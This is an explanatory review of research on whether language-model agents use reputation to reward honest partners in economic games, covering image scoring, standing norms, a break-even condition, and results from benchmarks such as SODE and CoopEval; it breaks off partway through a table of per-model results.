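# Do language-model agents use reputation to reward honest counterparts?

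## What it takes for a good record to pay

Reputation is what others know or believe about someone's past conduct, and it affects how they treat that person. Biologists and economists have long used it to explain why people deal fairly with strangers they will never meet again. The same question now arises for language-model agents, which are large language models that follow text instructions to make decisions in a game or market. When two such agents trade, a lie may well earn more money today than the truth. Honesty can earn as much over time only if later partners look at an agent's record and treat agents with good records better than those with bad ones. A record here is whatever a counterpart can see of an agent's past conduct, such as a score, a history of moves, a set of ratings or gossip.

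*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online market in which this choice comes up every round. Language-model agents play both the sellers and the buyers. A seller privately decides whether to produce high or low quality, then decides which quality to advertise. The price depends on the advertised quality and the production cost depends on the true quality, so a seller can increase its profit on a sale by producing low quality and advertising high quality. The buyer discovers the true quality only after paying, then leaves a thumbs-up if the product matched or beat the advertisement and a thumbs-down if it fell short. The next buyer can see the seller's totals before choosing.

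A seller who lied keeps all the extra profit if the next buyer ignores the thumbs-down, but loses some of it if that buyer goes elsewhere. It is therefore useful to measure the reward gap, which is how much more often agents cooperate with a partner who has a good record than with one who has a bad record. In a market, "cooperate" means buy.

### The games

Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner treated you, as when a buyer avoids a seller who cheated them. Indirect reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner treated others, as when a buyer avoids a seller they have never met because of bad ratings. Researchers study both with a few simple games.

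The prisoner's dilemma is the usual setting for direct reciprocity. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes a version in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn €3 each if both cooperate and €1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns €5 and the other player earns nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so in a single round two self-interested players end up with €1 each. Repeating the game changes this, as long as nobody knows which round is the last, because a player can then answer defection with defection. Tit for tat, the best-known strategy, cooperates on the first move and then copies the partner's previous move.

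The trust game is closer to a purchase because one side has to go first. In Milinski's example, a sender gets €10 and can keep it or pass it on. If the sender passes it on, the receiver gets triple that, €30, and may send back any part of it or none. An even split would return €15 to the sender. When deciding whether to pass the money on, the sender can rely only on the receiver's word or record.

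In the donor game, one player (the donor) can pay a cost c to give another (the recipient) a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, both get nothing. The same two players never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour, and any reward for the donor has to come from someone else who knows what the donor did. This makes the game a clean test of indirect reciprocity. If two players make the donor's choice towards each other at the same time, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player earns 2 if both help and 0 if both refuse. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3.

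### Image scoring

The standard model of how a record could work in the donor game comes from Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Each player has an image score, which rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player helps only recipients whose score reaches that player's own threshold. In one of their computer simulations, 100 players with random thresholds met in 125 random pairs per generation and left offspring in proportion to their earnings. After 166 generations, the only surviving strategy was to help anyone whose score was zero or higher. In that run, helping took only a tenth as much from the donor as it gave the recipient, and every player knew everyone's score.

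The second condition matters a good deal. In another set of runs, about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act, whatever the size of the group. Cooperative strategies made up on average 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Ten onlookers are only a tenth of a group of 100, so a player who refused there usually met people who had not heard about it.

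People do respond to such scores. Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, had eight groups of ten Swiss students play the donor game under pseudonyms. Giving cost the donor 2 francs and gave the recipient 4. Donors could see the recipient's decisions in earlier rounds. In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had a higher average score than those who got none. Russell, Stoilova and Dosoftei (2020), in *Cooperation through image scoring*, found the same with six groups of ten. Both studies compared average scores, so they show that people have a reward gap but not how large it is.

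People also seem to know that others check their record. Milinski reviews an experiment in which players paid into a shared pot under two pseudonyms, only one of which they kept for a later donor game. Players contributed much more under the pseudonym they kept.

### The break-even condition

Nowak and Sigmund derived a simple requirement for cooperation of this kind to last:

q × b > c

where q is the chance that a player knows the other's score. If help costs 1 and gives 3, the record has to be known more than a third of the time. The condition is necessary and does not suffice by itself, because the game must also go on long enough. The average number of rounds has to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which for b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.8 comes to about 2.4 rounds.

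A more serious problem for language-model agents is that the condition assumes everyone acts on the record whenever they know it, always helping the good and never helping the bad. But an agent may read a bad rating and buy anyway. The calculation therefore has to include how strongly agents react to the record, which is easy to do when the record shows only the last act.

Suppose that in every round each agent acts once (as a seller or a donor) and is once on the receiving end, each time with a new partner. An agent now has to decide whether to behave well, at a cost of c. If it does, its record will be good in the next round, and otherwise bad. The next round comes with probability w, the continuation probability. The next partner sees the record with probability q. If the partner sees it, a good record raises the chance of good treatment by g, the reward gap, and good treatment is worth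 b. If the partner does not see it, the honest and the dishonest agent fare alike. After that the agent acts again, its new act overwrites the old one, and today's decision has no further effect. Behaving well therefore pays if

w × q × g × b > c

or in words: the chance of another round, times the chance that the partner sees the record, times the reward gap, times the benefit, must exceed the cost. Nowak and Sigmund's own model contains a special case. With every score known, a player who always helps earns more than one who never does if w × b × (the share of players who discriminate) is larger than c. The share of discriminators stands in for the reward gap there, because they react completely and nobody else reacts at all. If in addition everyone discriminates and another round is nearly certain, the longer formula shrinks back to q × b > c.

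Suppose, for illustration, that b = 3, c = 1, the reward gap is 0.5 and the chance of another round is 0.9. If partners see the record 80% of the time, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.08, only slightly more than c, so honesty is barely worthwhile. At 70%, the product is 0.945 and honesty is not worthwhile. The threshold is about 74%, compared with a little over 33% under the classical condition with the same b and c. Most of the difference arises because the agents respond only partially to the records they see.

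Several things that happen in real markets push the product down further.

- Turns may not alternate. If chance decides in each round whether an agent gives or receives, it may never be on the receiving end before the game stops. Nowak and Sigmund's equations for this case replace w by w/(2 − w), which turns 0.9 into 0.82. The product at 80% visibility drops from 1.08 to 0.98, and honesty no longer pays.
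- Some lies pass for truth. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, show that when observers mistake some defections for cooperation, the value of behaving well shrinks in proportion. If one lie in ten goes unnoticed, 1.08 becomes 0.97.
- Ratings arrive late. In the market of Lei and colleagues a rating can become visible several rounds after the sale. With a last-act record and a delay of three rounds, the agent has to last three rounds before its conduct counts, so 0.9 becomes 0.9³, or 0.73, and the product falls to 0.87.

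The continuation probability also changes over an agent's life. In a known last round it is zero, so reputation gives the agent no reason to be honest. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that when self-interested agents know which round is last, cooperation breaks down in every earlier round too. Human sellers behave somewhat like this. Lei and colleagues cite Cabral and Hortaçsu's finding that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44% before they leave the site.

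When a record adds up a whole history instead of showing the last act, the effect of one lie depends on how many ratings the seller already has. A lie barely changes the totals of a seller with 500 thumbs-up, and a buyer who looks only at the overall share of good ratings will not notice it. The same lie can ruin the record of a seller with two ratings, and the damage lasts for many rounds. With cumulative ratings, the formula is therefore a guide to what matters, and g must be the total change in treatment that one more act produces over all later rounds.

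### When refusing a cheat looks like cheating

A weakness of image scoring is that it lowers an agent's score after any refusal, even a refusal to help a known cheat. With the illustrative numbers, an agent with a good score that refuses a cheat saves the 1 unit it would spend on helping but loses a good score worth 1.08 units, so it does better to help the cheat.

Helping raises an agent's score equally whether the partner is honest or dishonest, so the same inequality determines whether helping either one is worthwhile. When it holds, self-interested agents should help everybody. But agents who help everybody have no reward gap. As they become more common, the gap in the whole population shrinks, and at some point cheating becomes worthwhile again.

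In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, discriminating players drove out defectors, unconditional helpers slowly replaced the discriminating players, and then the defectors came back, restarting the cycle. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes unconditional helpers as second-order free riders because they give their share but leave the burden of refusing cheats to others.

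To fix this, observers need second-order information, meaning how a partner's own past partners had behaved, which shows whether a refusal to help was deserved. The economist Robert Sugden had already proposed a rule of this type, called standing, under which a player loses good standing only by refusing to help someone in good standing. Ohtsuki and Iwasa later went through the possible rules for assigning good and bad reputations and identified eight, known as the leading eight, that keep cooperation stable.

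According to Glynatsi and colleagues, the eight share these features. Good players help good players and stay good by doing so. Anyone who refuses to help a good player becomes bad, but a good player may refuse to help a bad one and remain good. A bad player can recover by helping a good one. The eight differ in how they judge the remaining cases, above all help given to a bad player. The table compares image scoring with two of the eight. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) argue that the second of these, stern judging, succeeds partly because it is so simple, with every act either clearly right or clearly wrong.

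| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

The last row removes the incentive to help cheats. Under simple standing or stern judging, an agent that turns a cheat away saves the cost of 1 and keeps its good record. Under stern judging, an agent that helps a cheat also loses its good record. For both norms, Glynatsi and colleagues find that the long-run advantage of a good reputation equals exactly one extra benefit b. The break-even condition gives it the same value before the discounts for visibility, partial reaction and an early end.

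Standing requires more information than image scoring. To judge a refusal, an observer has to know whether the recipient was bad, which may depend on whether the recipient's own last refusal was justified, and so on. Milinski points out that one missing link can leave the observer unable to judge, whereas a player with an image score of +15 still looks good if a few interactions are missing. He thinks this is why people lean towards scoring. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, one player in each group had secret instructions always to refuse help. When other players then refused to help this person, the group withheld help from them almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts.

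Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, found more support for the idea that people use second-order information. Their 604 Japanese participants rated donors in short written scenarios, and gave lower ratings to those who had refused a good recipient than to those who had refused a bad one. However, Tateishi and Imada told participants the recipient's reputation and checked that they had taken it in, while players in Milinski's experiment had money at stake and many interactions to keep track of. People seem able to excuse a justified refusal when they are given the facts, but less likely to do so during a game. Language-model agents might not have the same difficulty, since they can have the full history in their instructions. Some of the strategies that evolved in Vallinder and Hughes' donor game came to use second-order information.

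The problem arises where the same agents both give and receive, and where the record shows that an agent refused but not why. It does not arise in the market of Lei and colleagues, where only sellers have ratings, so a buyer who avoids a dishonest seller has no rating of its own to lose.

### Reward and punishment

An agent can have a good record, a bad record or none. The reward gap combines two differences in how agents treat these partners. The reward is the difference between a good record and no record, and the punishment is the difference between no record and a bad one. Suppose, again only for illustration, that agents cooperate with 80% of partners who have a good record, 60% of those with none and 30% of those with a bad one. The gap is 50 points, as in the earlier example, with 20 points of reward and 30 of punishment.

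The punishment half is how much better partners treat an unknown agent than a known cheat, and a newcomer's first deals depend on it. If it is zero, partners treat every new seller like a known cheat, and an honest one may never get the first sale it needs to prove itself. The reward half is how much better partners treat an agent with a long honest record than a newcomer. If it is zero, a seller with years of honest sales gets the same terms as a stranger.

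The split between reward and punishment also matters because a software agent can change its identity. An agent that can drop a bad record and return under a new name escapes the punishment half, so only the reward half gives it a reason to behave. In the example, counting only the reward half gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.43, far below the cost of 1, although the full gap would have been enough. A market where new identities are easy to get therefore needs agents that pay extra for a proven record. But the more extra they pay, the harder it is for honest newcomers to get started.

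Theory and human evidence differ on how strangers are treated compared with partners who have good or bad records. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, discriminating players give a stranger the benefit of the doubt with some probability, and where indirect reciprocity works at all, selection drives this probability up towards one. Players then treat a stranger exactly like someone with a good score, so a good record earns nothing extra and the whole difference between good and bad records is punishment. This works in the model because nobody can escape a bad score by changing identity. People appear to place strangers in the middle. In the scenario experiment of *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, participants gave neutral ratings to recipients about whom they had no information. People may therefore both reward good records and punish bad ones,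 at least in their ratings, which require no sacrifice, unlike donations. To separate reward from punishment in language models, an experiment needs partners with no record as well as partners with good and bad ones.

### Honesty and generosity

So far "behaving well" has covered both telling the truth and giving something away, but most of the games record giving. An image score counts acts of help, and nobody in a plain donor game makes a statement that could be false. A donor who announces that it will give nothing, and then gives nothing, is honest but ends up with a bad score. One who breaks a promise to one player while helping another still gains a point. In the trust game, a receiver who keeps all €30 has been selfish, but has been dishonest only if it had promised to share.

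The ratings in the market of Lei and colleagues do track truthfulness rather than generosity, so a seller that offers low quality and says so earns a thumbs-up. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) uses a related design, in which language-model merchants can add or remove claims in a product listing, and their sales depend partly on a star rating from 0 to 5. The instructions mention the rating but not that invented claims lower it, so the merchants have to learn that from experience.

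The break-even condition also applies to honesty if its terms are redefined. The cost c becomes the profit a seller gives up by telling the truth. This could be the higher price it could have charged by mislabelling low quality, or the production cost it could have saved by not delivering what it advertised. The benefit b becomes the seller's profit from a sale won by a better record. These values need not resemble the 1 and 3 of a donor game, and if a seller gives up no profit by telling the truth, its honesty is not evidence that reputation had an effect.

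The biggest difference between generosity and honesty is how easily each can be observed. A recipient knows at once whether help has arrived. A buyer may need weeks to find out that a battery lasts half as long as the listing promised, and may never find out that "ethically sourced" was false. Lei and colleagues remove this difficulty by revealing the true quality after every purchase. Outside such a simulation, some lies will earn good ratings, and each one narrows the gap between the records of honest and dishonest sellers. Agents that react strongly to records of generosity could still do little to reward honesty, either because they give less weight to a record of truth-telling or because the record they see is wrong.

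## Treatment of strangers with high and low scores

The most direct way to measure the reward gap is to show an agent a stranger's score and see what the agent does. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) did this with five language models. Each model played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with a stranger. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in Milinski's example, but in points instead of euros. Before choosing, the model saw the stranger's public score, from −5 to +5, and a short list of the stranger's recent moves. The score was an image score for those moves, so four cooperations and one defection gave +3.

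Jung and colleagues prepared 1,000 such trials, spread about evenly over the eleven scores. In half, the instructions said that future opponents would see the model's move and that the model's own score would go up or down by one point. In the other half, they said that the move was anonymous and would leave no record. Ten extra trials gave no information about the stranger.

The reward gap is the cooperation rate with high scorers (+3 to +5) minus the rate with low scorers (−5 to −3). It was 53.2 percentage points for three reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and 37.2 points for two instruction-tuned models, which follow requests but have no extra training in reasoning.

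Neither group stood to gain points by favouring high scorers. Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating if the stranger defects, and 2 points more if the stranger cooperates. A model would therefore earn the most points by defecting against everybody. Protecting its own score would give it a reason to cooperate, but not to favour high scorers, since the scoring rule also deducts a point for defecting against a cheat. If anything, a model weighing points against its score would cooperate more with low scorers, because cooperating gives up fewer points when the stranger defects. The gap probably reflects a habit of answering good conduct with good conduct, which the models could have picked up from human writing.

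In the one exception to this pattern, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with +5 than against one with +4 when their moves were anonymous. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models exploit highly trustworthy partners once their own reputation is no longer at stake. This fits the payoffs, because defecting against a stranger who cooperates with probability p earns 1 + p points more than cooperating, so cheating gains the most against the most reliable partner. But the result is only a hint, because the difference was small and the trial set has only about 45 anonymous trials at each score. The two kinds of stranger also had histories of different lengths, since an odd number of moves can't add up to 4 or an even number to 5.

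The trials without a score could in principle show how much of the gap is reward and how much is punishment, but there were only ten, all anonymous. The reasoning models cooperated in 60% of them and the instruction-tuned models in 20%. Even if every model answered all ten, that is 18 of 30 choices for the reasoning models and 4 of 20 for the instruction-tuned models. The true rates could then be anywhere from about 42% to 75% and from about 8% to 42%, respectively, and these ranges are too wide to separate reward from punishment.

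### Being observed

The models responded more to others' records than to the prospect of having a record themselves. Telling the reasoning models that future opponents would see their move raised their cooperation by 0.116. For the instruction-tuned models the increase was 0.039, and at some scores they cooperated more when no one would see their move. These trials included no future opponents, so the figures measure a response to a sentence in the instructions.

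Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, similarly separated rewarding others' good conduct from building one's own reputation, but with human players. Only half of the players could build a reputation at any time. Some players rewarded others' good conduct even when doing so couldn't improve their own record, but strategic concern for reputation also substantially affected who helped.

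Observation may matter more when play continues. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, put groups of ten agents into a public goods game, in which each agent decides how much to pay into a shared pool that is then tripled and split equally. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. When they saw only the group's average, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points of their wealth per round. When they saw what each agent had paid, this decline nearly disappeared. The agents may have minded being seen, or seeing others pay may have reassured them. They can't have been specifically rewarding good contributors, because everyone shares the pool equally. In a final round with strangers and no history, most agents went back to acting in their own interest.

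### What the gap is worth

In SODE, a partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to an agent that also cooperates (3 instead of 0) and 4 to an agent that defects (5 instead of 1). A reward gap of 0.532 is therefore worth about 1.6 points per meeting to a cooperator and 2.1 to a defector. By cooperating, an agent loses 1 point if its partner defects and 2 if its partner cooperates, compared with defecting. If one cooperative act could raise an agent's score from low to high, and the next partner was sure to see it, a cooperator's gain would cover the smaller loss but not quite the larger. With the instruction-tuned models' gap of 0.372, the gain would be 1.1 points, barely enough to cover the smaller loss.

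Cooperating adds only one point to an agent's score, though, and defecting subtracts one, so an agent that cooperates ends up two points higher than if it had defected. The average high score is +4 and the average low score is −4, so two points are a quarter of the gap between them. If cooperation rises linearly with the score, those two points increase the next partner's cooperation by 0.133, which raises a cooperator's payoff by 0.4 points.

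The gain from one good act is small, but it recurs at later meetings. An agent that gives up 1 point to act well recovers it after three meetings, and one that gives up 2 points recovers them after about five. Among instruction-tuned partners, this takes four and eight meetings. Whether the act counts for that many meetings depends on the chance of another round and on how far back the record goes. If that chance is 0.9 and the record shows only the last five moves, one good act brings in about 1.5 points before it drops out, which is enough to recover 1 point but not 2. If the score is a running count of all moves, the act brings in 3.6 points, which is enough in both cases.

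The calculation's assumption of an even rise is rough, because one more good act may add very little near the top of the scale, especially if some partners see a perfect score as a chance to cheat. The calculation also assumes that the score is true. In SODE the experimenter supplies the score and it always matches the list of moves, so the models never had to judge whether a +5 was earned or faked.

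### Thirty rounds with the same partner

Jung and colleagues also tested direct reciprocity, with a model playing 30 rounds against one partner and seeing no score. The partners were simple programs modelled on those that people played against in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014). The strongly generous program begins by cooperating, always answers cooperation with cooperation, and forgives some defections. The strongly extortionate program begins by defecting, answers cooperation with cooperation only 54% to 69% of the time, and never cooperates after a defection. Each program also had a milder version.

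The table shows how much more often each model cooperated with generous programs than with extortionate ones. The last column compares how often each model cooperated after a round in which both sides cooperated and after a round in which only the partner defected.

| Model | Type | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after a betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
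| Olmo-3-7B-Think | reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |

On average, the reasoning models distinguished between the two kinds of partner (+0.29) and the instruction-tuned models did not (−0.03). The split between the groups is less clear than these averages suggest. Olmo, a reasoning model, discriminated less than Gemma, an instruction-tuned model, and the two models with a clear difference both belong to the Qwen family or derive from it. Llama cooperated more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

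Jung and colleagues call the instruction-tuned models' behaviour passive compliance and see it as a weakness. But giving in can earn more points against these programs, which never learn. The strongly extortionate program's published probabilities imply that a player who always cooperates with it earns about 1.8 points per round, compared with 1 for always defecting. In the experiment of Hilbe and colleagues, people still punished extortion by withholding cooperation, even though this lowered their own earnings, and the extortioners ended up earning less than generous players did.

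The reasoning models made a mistake with generous partners that lost them more points. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B often calculated only the current round's payoff. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1, so the model defected. But against the strongly generous program, always cooperating earns 3 points per round, while always defecting earns about 2.3.

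To correct this, Jung and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions reminding the model that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. Only two models got the reminder. Qwen3-8B's difference between generous and extortionate partners rose from +0.53 to +0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous ones. Llama hardly changed, from −0.12 to −0.10. The group summary in *SODE* compares Qwen's +0.80 with the three-model average of +0.29 instead of Qwen's own +0.53, which makes the effect look about twice as large as it was.

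Jung and colleagues conclude that a reminder about future reputation can restore cooperation, but the sentence they used as the reminder does not refer to reputation, and they did not use it in the test with scored strangers. It might widen the gap between the rewards given to strangers with high and low scores, or it might raise cooperation with everybody. A good record would become more valuable only if the gap widened.

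In a third SODE test, five copies of a model played one another in pairs for ten rounds at a time. They could see how often players had cooperated in earlier matches, but not which players had done so. When two of the five were instructed to keep cooperating, the others cooperated about 9 percentage points more if they were reasoning models and 10 points less if they were instruction-tuned. The reasoning models responded to a more cooperative group, but because the records were anonymous, no player's good record could follow it into later matches.

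### Tests on stronger models

The models in SODE are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Three papers from October 2026 use larger models, but none repeats the SODE test exactly.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner. Beforehand, they told the model either that a questionnaire had shown the partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that they knew nothing about the partner. The models cooperated in 61.9% of rounds with partners labelled cooperative and 41.5% with those labelled competitive. How the partner played mattered far more. The models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with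 extortionate ones. The 20-point difference between labels is an average over a whole game in which the partner soon revealed its behaviour, so it can't be compared directly with the 53 points in SODE. A questionnaire result is also weaker evidence than a list of past moves.

This experiment includes a full set of partners with no reputation, which SODE largely lacks. The models treated these partners much like those with a good reputation, mostly copying the moves of extortionate partners and cooperating throughout with generous ones. Only a bad label clearly changed their play. Claude, for example, tended to defect first against generous partners with a bad label, then quickly switch to cooperation. The models therefore mostly punished bad reputations and did little to reward good ones. In *CoopEval* (2026), where models see partners' past moves, they even cooperated less with partners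 who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

The last round gives a more precise view because the models knew that nothing would follow it. With generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, whatever the label. Only Gemini's choice depended on reputation. It cooperated in 26 of 30 games when the partner had a good label, 20 of 30 when the partner had no label and 9 of 30 when the label was bad. Gemini's cooperation rate therefore differed by 57 percentage points between good and bad labels, with 20 points from rewarding good labels and 37 from punishing bad ones. These figures are approximate because each label had only 30 games.

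Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used records of conduct instead of labels. In their trust game, a model chose how much of $10 to send a stranger after seeing how the stranger had treated earlier senders. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one on documents that describe AI users as helpful to others and one on documents that describe them as exploitative. The first version sent about $8.60 to a person with ten fair exchanges on record and $4.30 to one with ten exploitative exchanges. The second sent $7.30 and $0.08, respectively. Training documents about people can therefore change how strongly a model reacts to the same record.

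It is less clear that the models read the records sensibly. Both versions sent nothing to a stranger with three exploitative exchanges on record, but the first version sent money when the record showed ten. The second version refused to send money to a person with an exploitative record, but sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record would decide how much came back. The record gave the same reason to expect a loss in both cases, so expected loss alone does not explain the refusal.

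*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) covers the broadest set of models, with fifteen OpenAI models up to GPT-6 Astra and the main tests repeated on three Claude models. Agents belonged to arbitrary groups and divided ten points between two others, and they could keep some for themselves. In one test, the recipient from the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent, and the recipient from the other group had been generous. The eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. This test concerns direct reciprocity rather than reputation, but it suggests that small models may be worse at giving weight to an individual's record when another factor competes with it.

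Chen also tested a record of dishonesty. When the log included a group member's cheating in a tournament, fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models gave that member roughly zero points. Without that record, GPT-4.1 gave the same member 6.9 points and GPT-5.4 gave all ten. The models punished the cheating severely even though it had not harmed the agent dividing the points. GPT-5.6 Terra gave a cheater 5.6 points instead of zero if the cheater had shared the prize with the group.

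## Reputation compared with repeated play, mediators and contracts

In the tests with scored strangers, the experimenters wrote the records. Agents in a market earn their own, and whether a good record helps them depends on how other agents choose to react. *CoopEval*, a benchmark by Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues, tests agents under these conditions. It compares four ways of getting agents to cooperate, and reputation came last, behind repeated play with the same partner, mediators and contracts.

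Five models in six configurations played four games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on low reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, the cheapest of the five.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A lone defector earns 3 and its partner nothing. Cooperating therefore costs 1 point and gives the partner 2.
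- In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or pay it into a pool. The pool grows by half and everyone gets an equal share, so a player gets back only half of what it pays in.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Both do well at 5, but each gains by going slightly lower than the other, all the way down to 2.
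- In the trust game, an investor has already handed over $1 and decides whether to add $4. The other player's business quadruples the money, and that player decides at the same time whether to share it equally. Full investment and sharing give each player 10 points. If the other player keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

When the models played a single round without reputation, a mediator or a contract, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time, so any cooperation beyond that level has to come from the added arrangement.

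### A round with reputation

A round under reputation has four steps.

1. The program draws new partners at random for every agent.
2. The agent reads the rules and payoffs, with the actions labelled only A0, A1 and so on. The instructions tell it to maximise its own total points. They add that its future partners will see what it does, and that another round follows with a probability of 80%.
3. The agent sees its own last three rounds and its partner's last three, including what both sides did and how many points they earned.
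4. The agent gives a probability for each action, and the program draws the action from those probabilities.

In a second version, the agent also gets second-order information. For each of the partner's past matches, it sees what the other player had done before that match, and what that player's earlier partners had done before that, as far back as the three-round window reaches.

Every run lasts 15 rounds, but the researchers weight each round's points by the chance that a game that could stop after any round would get that far. The second round counts 0.8 times as much as the first, and the third 0.64 times. This gives the average result of such a game without random variation in when it stops.

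*CoopEval* does not give the exact make-up of the pool, but the scores confirm that it mixed different models. In the public goods game with second-order information, Gemini with reasoning averaged 0.947 points. A group of copies of one model can't average less than 1, the score everyone gets when nobody contributes, so other models must have taken advantage of Gemini.

Random drawing also allows the same two agents to meet again, unlike in a donor game. The sample prompt numbers its agents up to 10 and pairs an agent with the same partner two rounds in a row. If the real pool was about that small, some of the cooperation under reputation was direct reciprocity.

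### The three alternatives

Under repetition, the agent keeps the same partner throughout. Repetition and reputation both use a three-round history and an 80% chance of another round, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of changing partners.

A mediator is a program that plays for any agent that delegates to it, and its moves depend on how many agents delegate. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects if only one does, so nobody can exploit an agent that delegates. Each agent proposes a mediator, then all of them vote on which proposals they would accept, and the one with the most votes is used in the game.

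A contract makes payments between players depend on their actions. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma any player who defects must pay the other 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the 2 points from cooperating. Cooperating is also better against a defector, because it earns 2 points in compensation, while mutual defection earns 1. Agents propose contracts and vote on them in the same way, and the winning contract applies only if everyone signs.

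Under repeated play and reputation, an agent benefits from cooperating only if other agents choose to cooperate in return. Mediators and contracts do not require anyone to reward a good record, because a program carries out the rule once it is in place.

### Why reputation could have worked as well

In theory, all four arrangements can support full cooperation. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can earn more by changing only its own. *CoopEval* considers any game that has such an equilibrium and another outcome that is better for every player, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It proves that each arrangement makes the better outcome an equilibrium too, provided that, for repetition and reputation, another round is likely enough.

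For reputation with second-order information, the proof uses a strict version of standing, in which an agent that defects when all its partners are good stays bad forever. When agents see only their partner's own record, the proof uses a harsher rule, under which an agent cooperates only if every visible action was cooperative. That rule supports only a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the threat to punish need not be credible, because an agent that punishes a defector adds a defection to its own record. When the history is cut to a few rounds, as in the experiment, only the weaker guarantee is available for repeated play and for both kinds of reputation.

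Reputation still gave agents enough incentive to cooperate. An agent that defects against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point. If its next three partners see this and defect, and it defects too, it earns 1 point instead of 2 in each of those rounds. Weighted by the chance of reaching each round, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95 points, almost twice the gain.

Universal defection is also an equilibrium. If all the others defect regardless of an agent's record, a good record brings no benefit, and the agent does best to defect too. The theorem shows that cooperation can last once agents expect it of one another, but not that six models with no way to talk will come to expect it.

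### How much cooperation each arrangement produced

The scores below run from 0 (what agents earn if everyone defects) to 1 (what they earn if everyone cooperates fully). In the prisoner's dilemma, the score equals the average cooperation rate.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
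| Reputation, second-order | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Reputation raised cooperation substantially in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, but not at all in the traveler's dilemma. Repeated play raised cooperation more than reputation did in every game, with the same payoffs and length of history, so the models were much better at sustaining cooperation with one partner than with changing partners.

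The researchers ran each combination only three times and warn that individual results may not be statistically significant. They base their conclusions on averages over all of the study's more than 50,000 decisions. The gap between repetition and reputation is reliable by that standard, but the gap between the two kinds of reputation is less reliable because nearly two-thirds of it comes from the trust game.

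The results by model are more surprising.

| Model | Reputation, own record | Reputation, second-order | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
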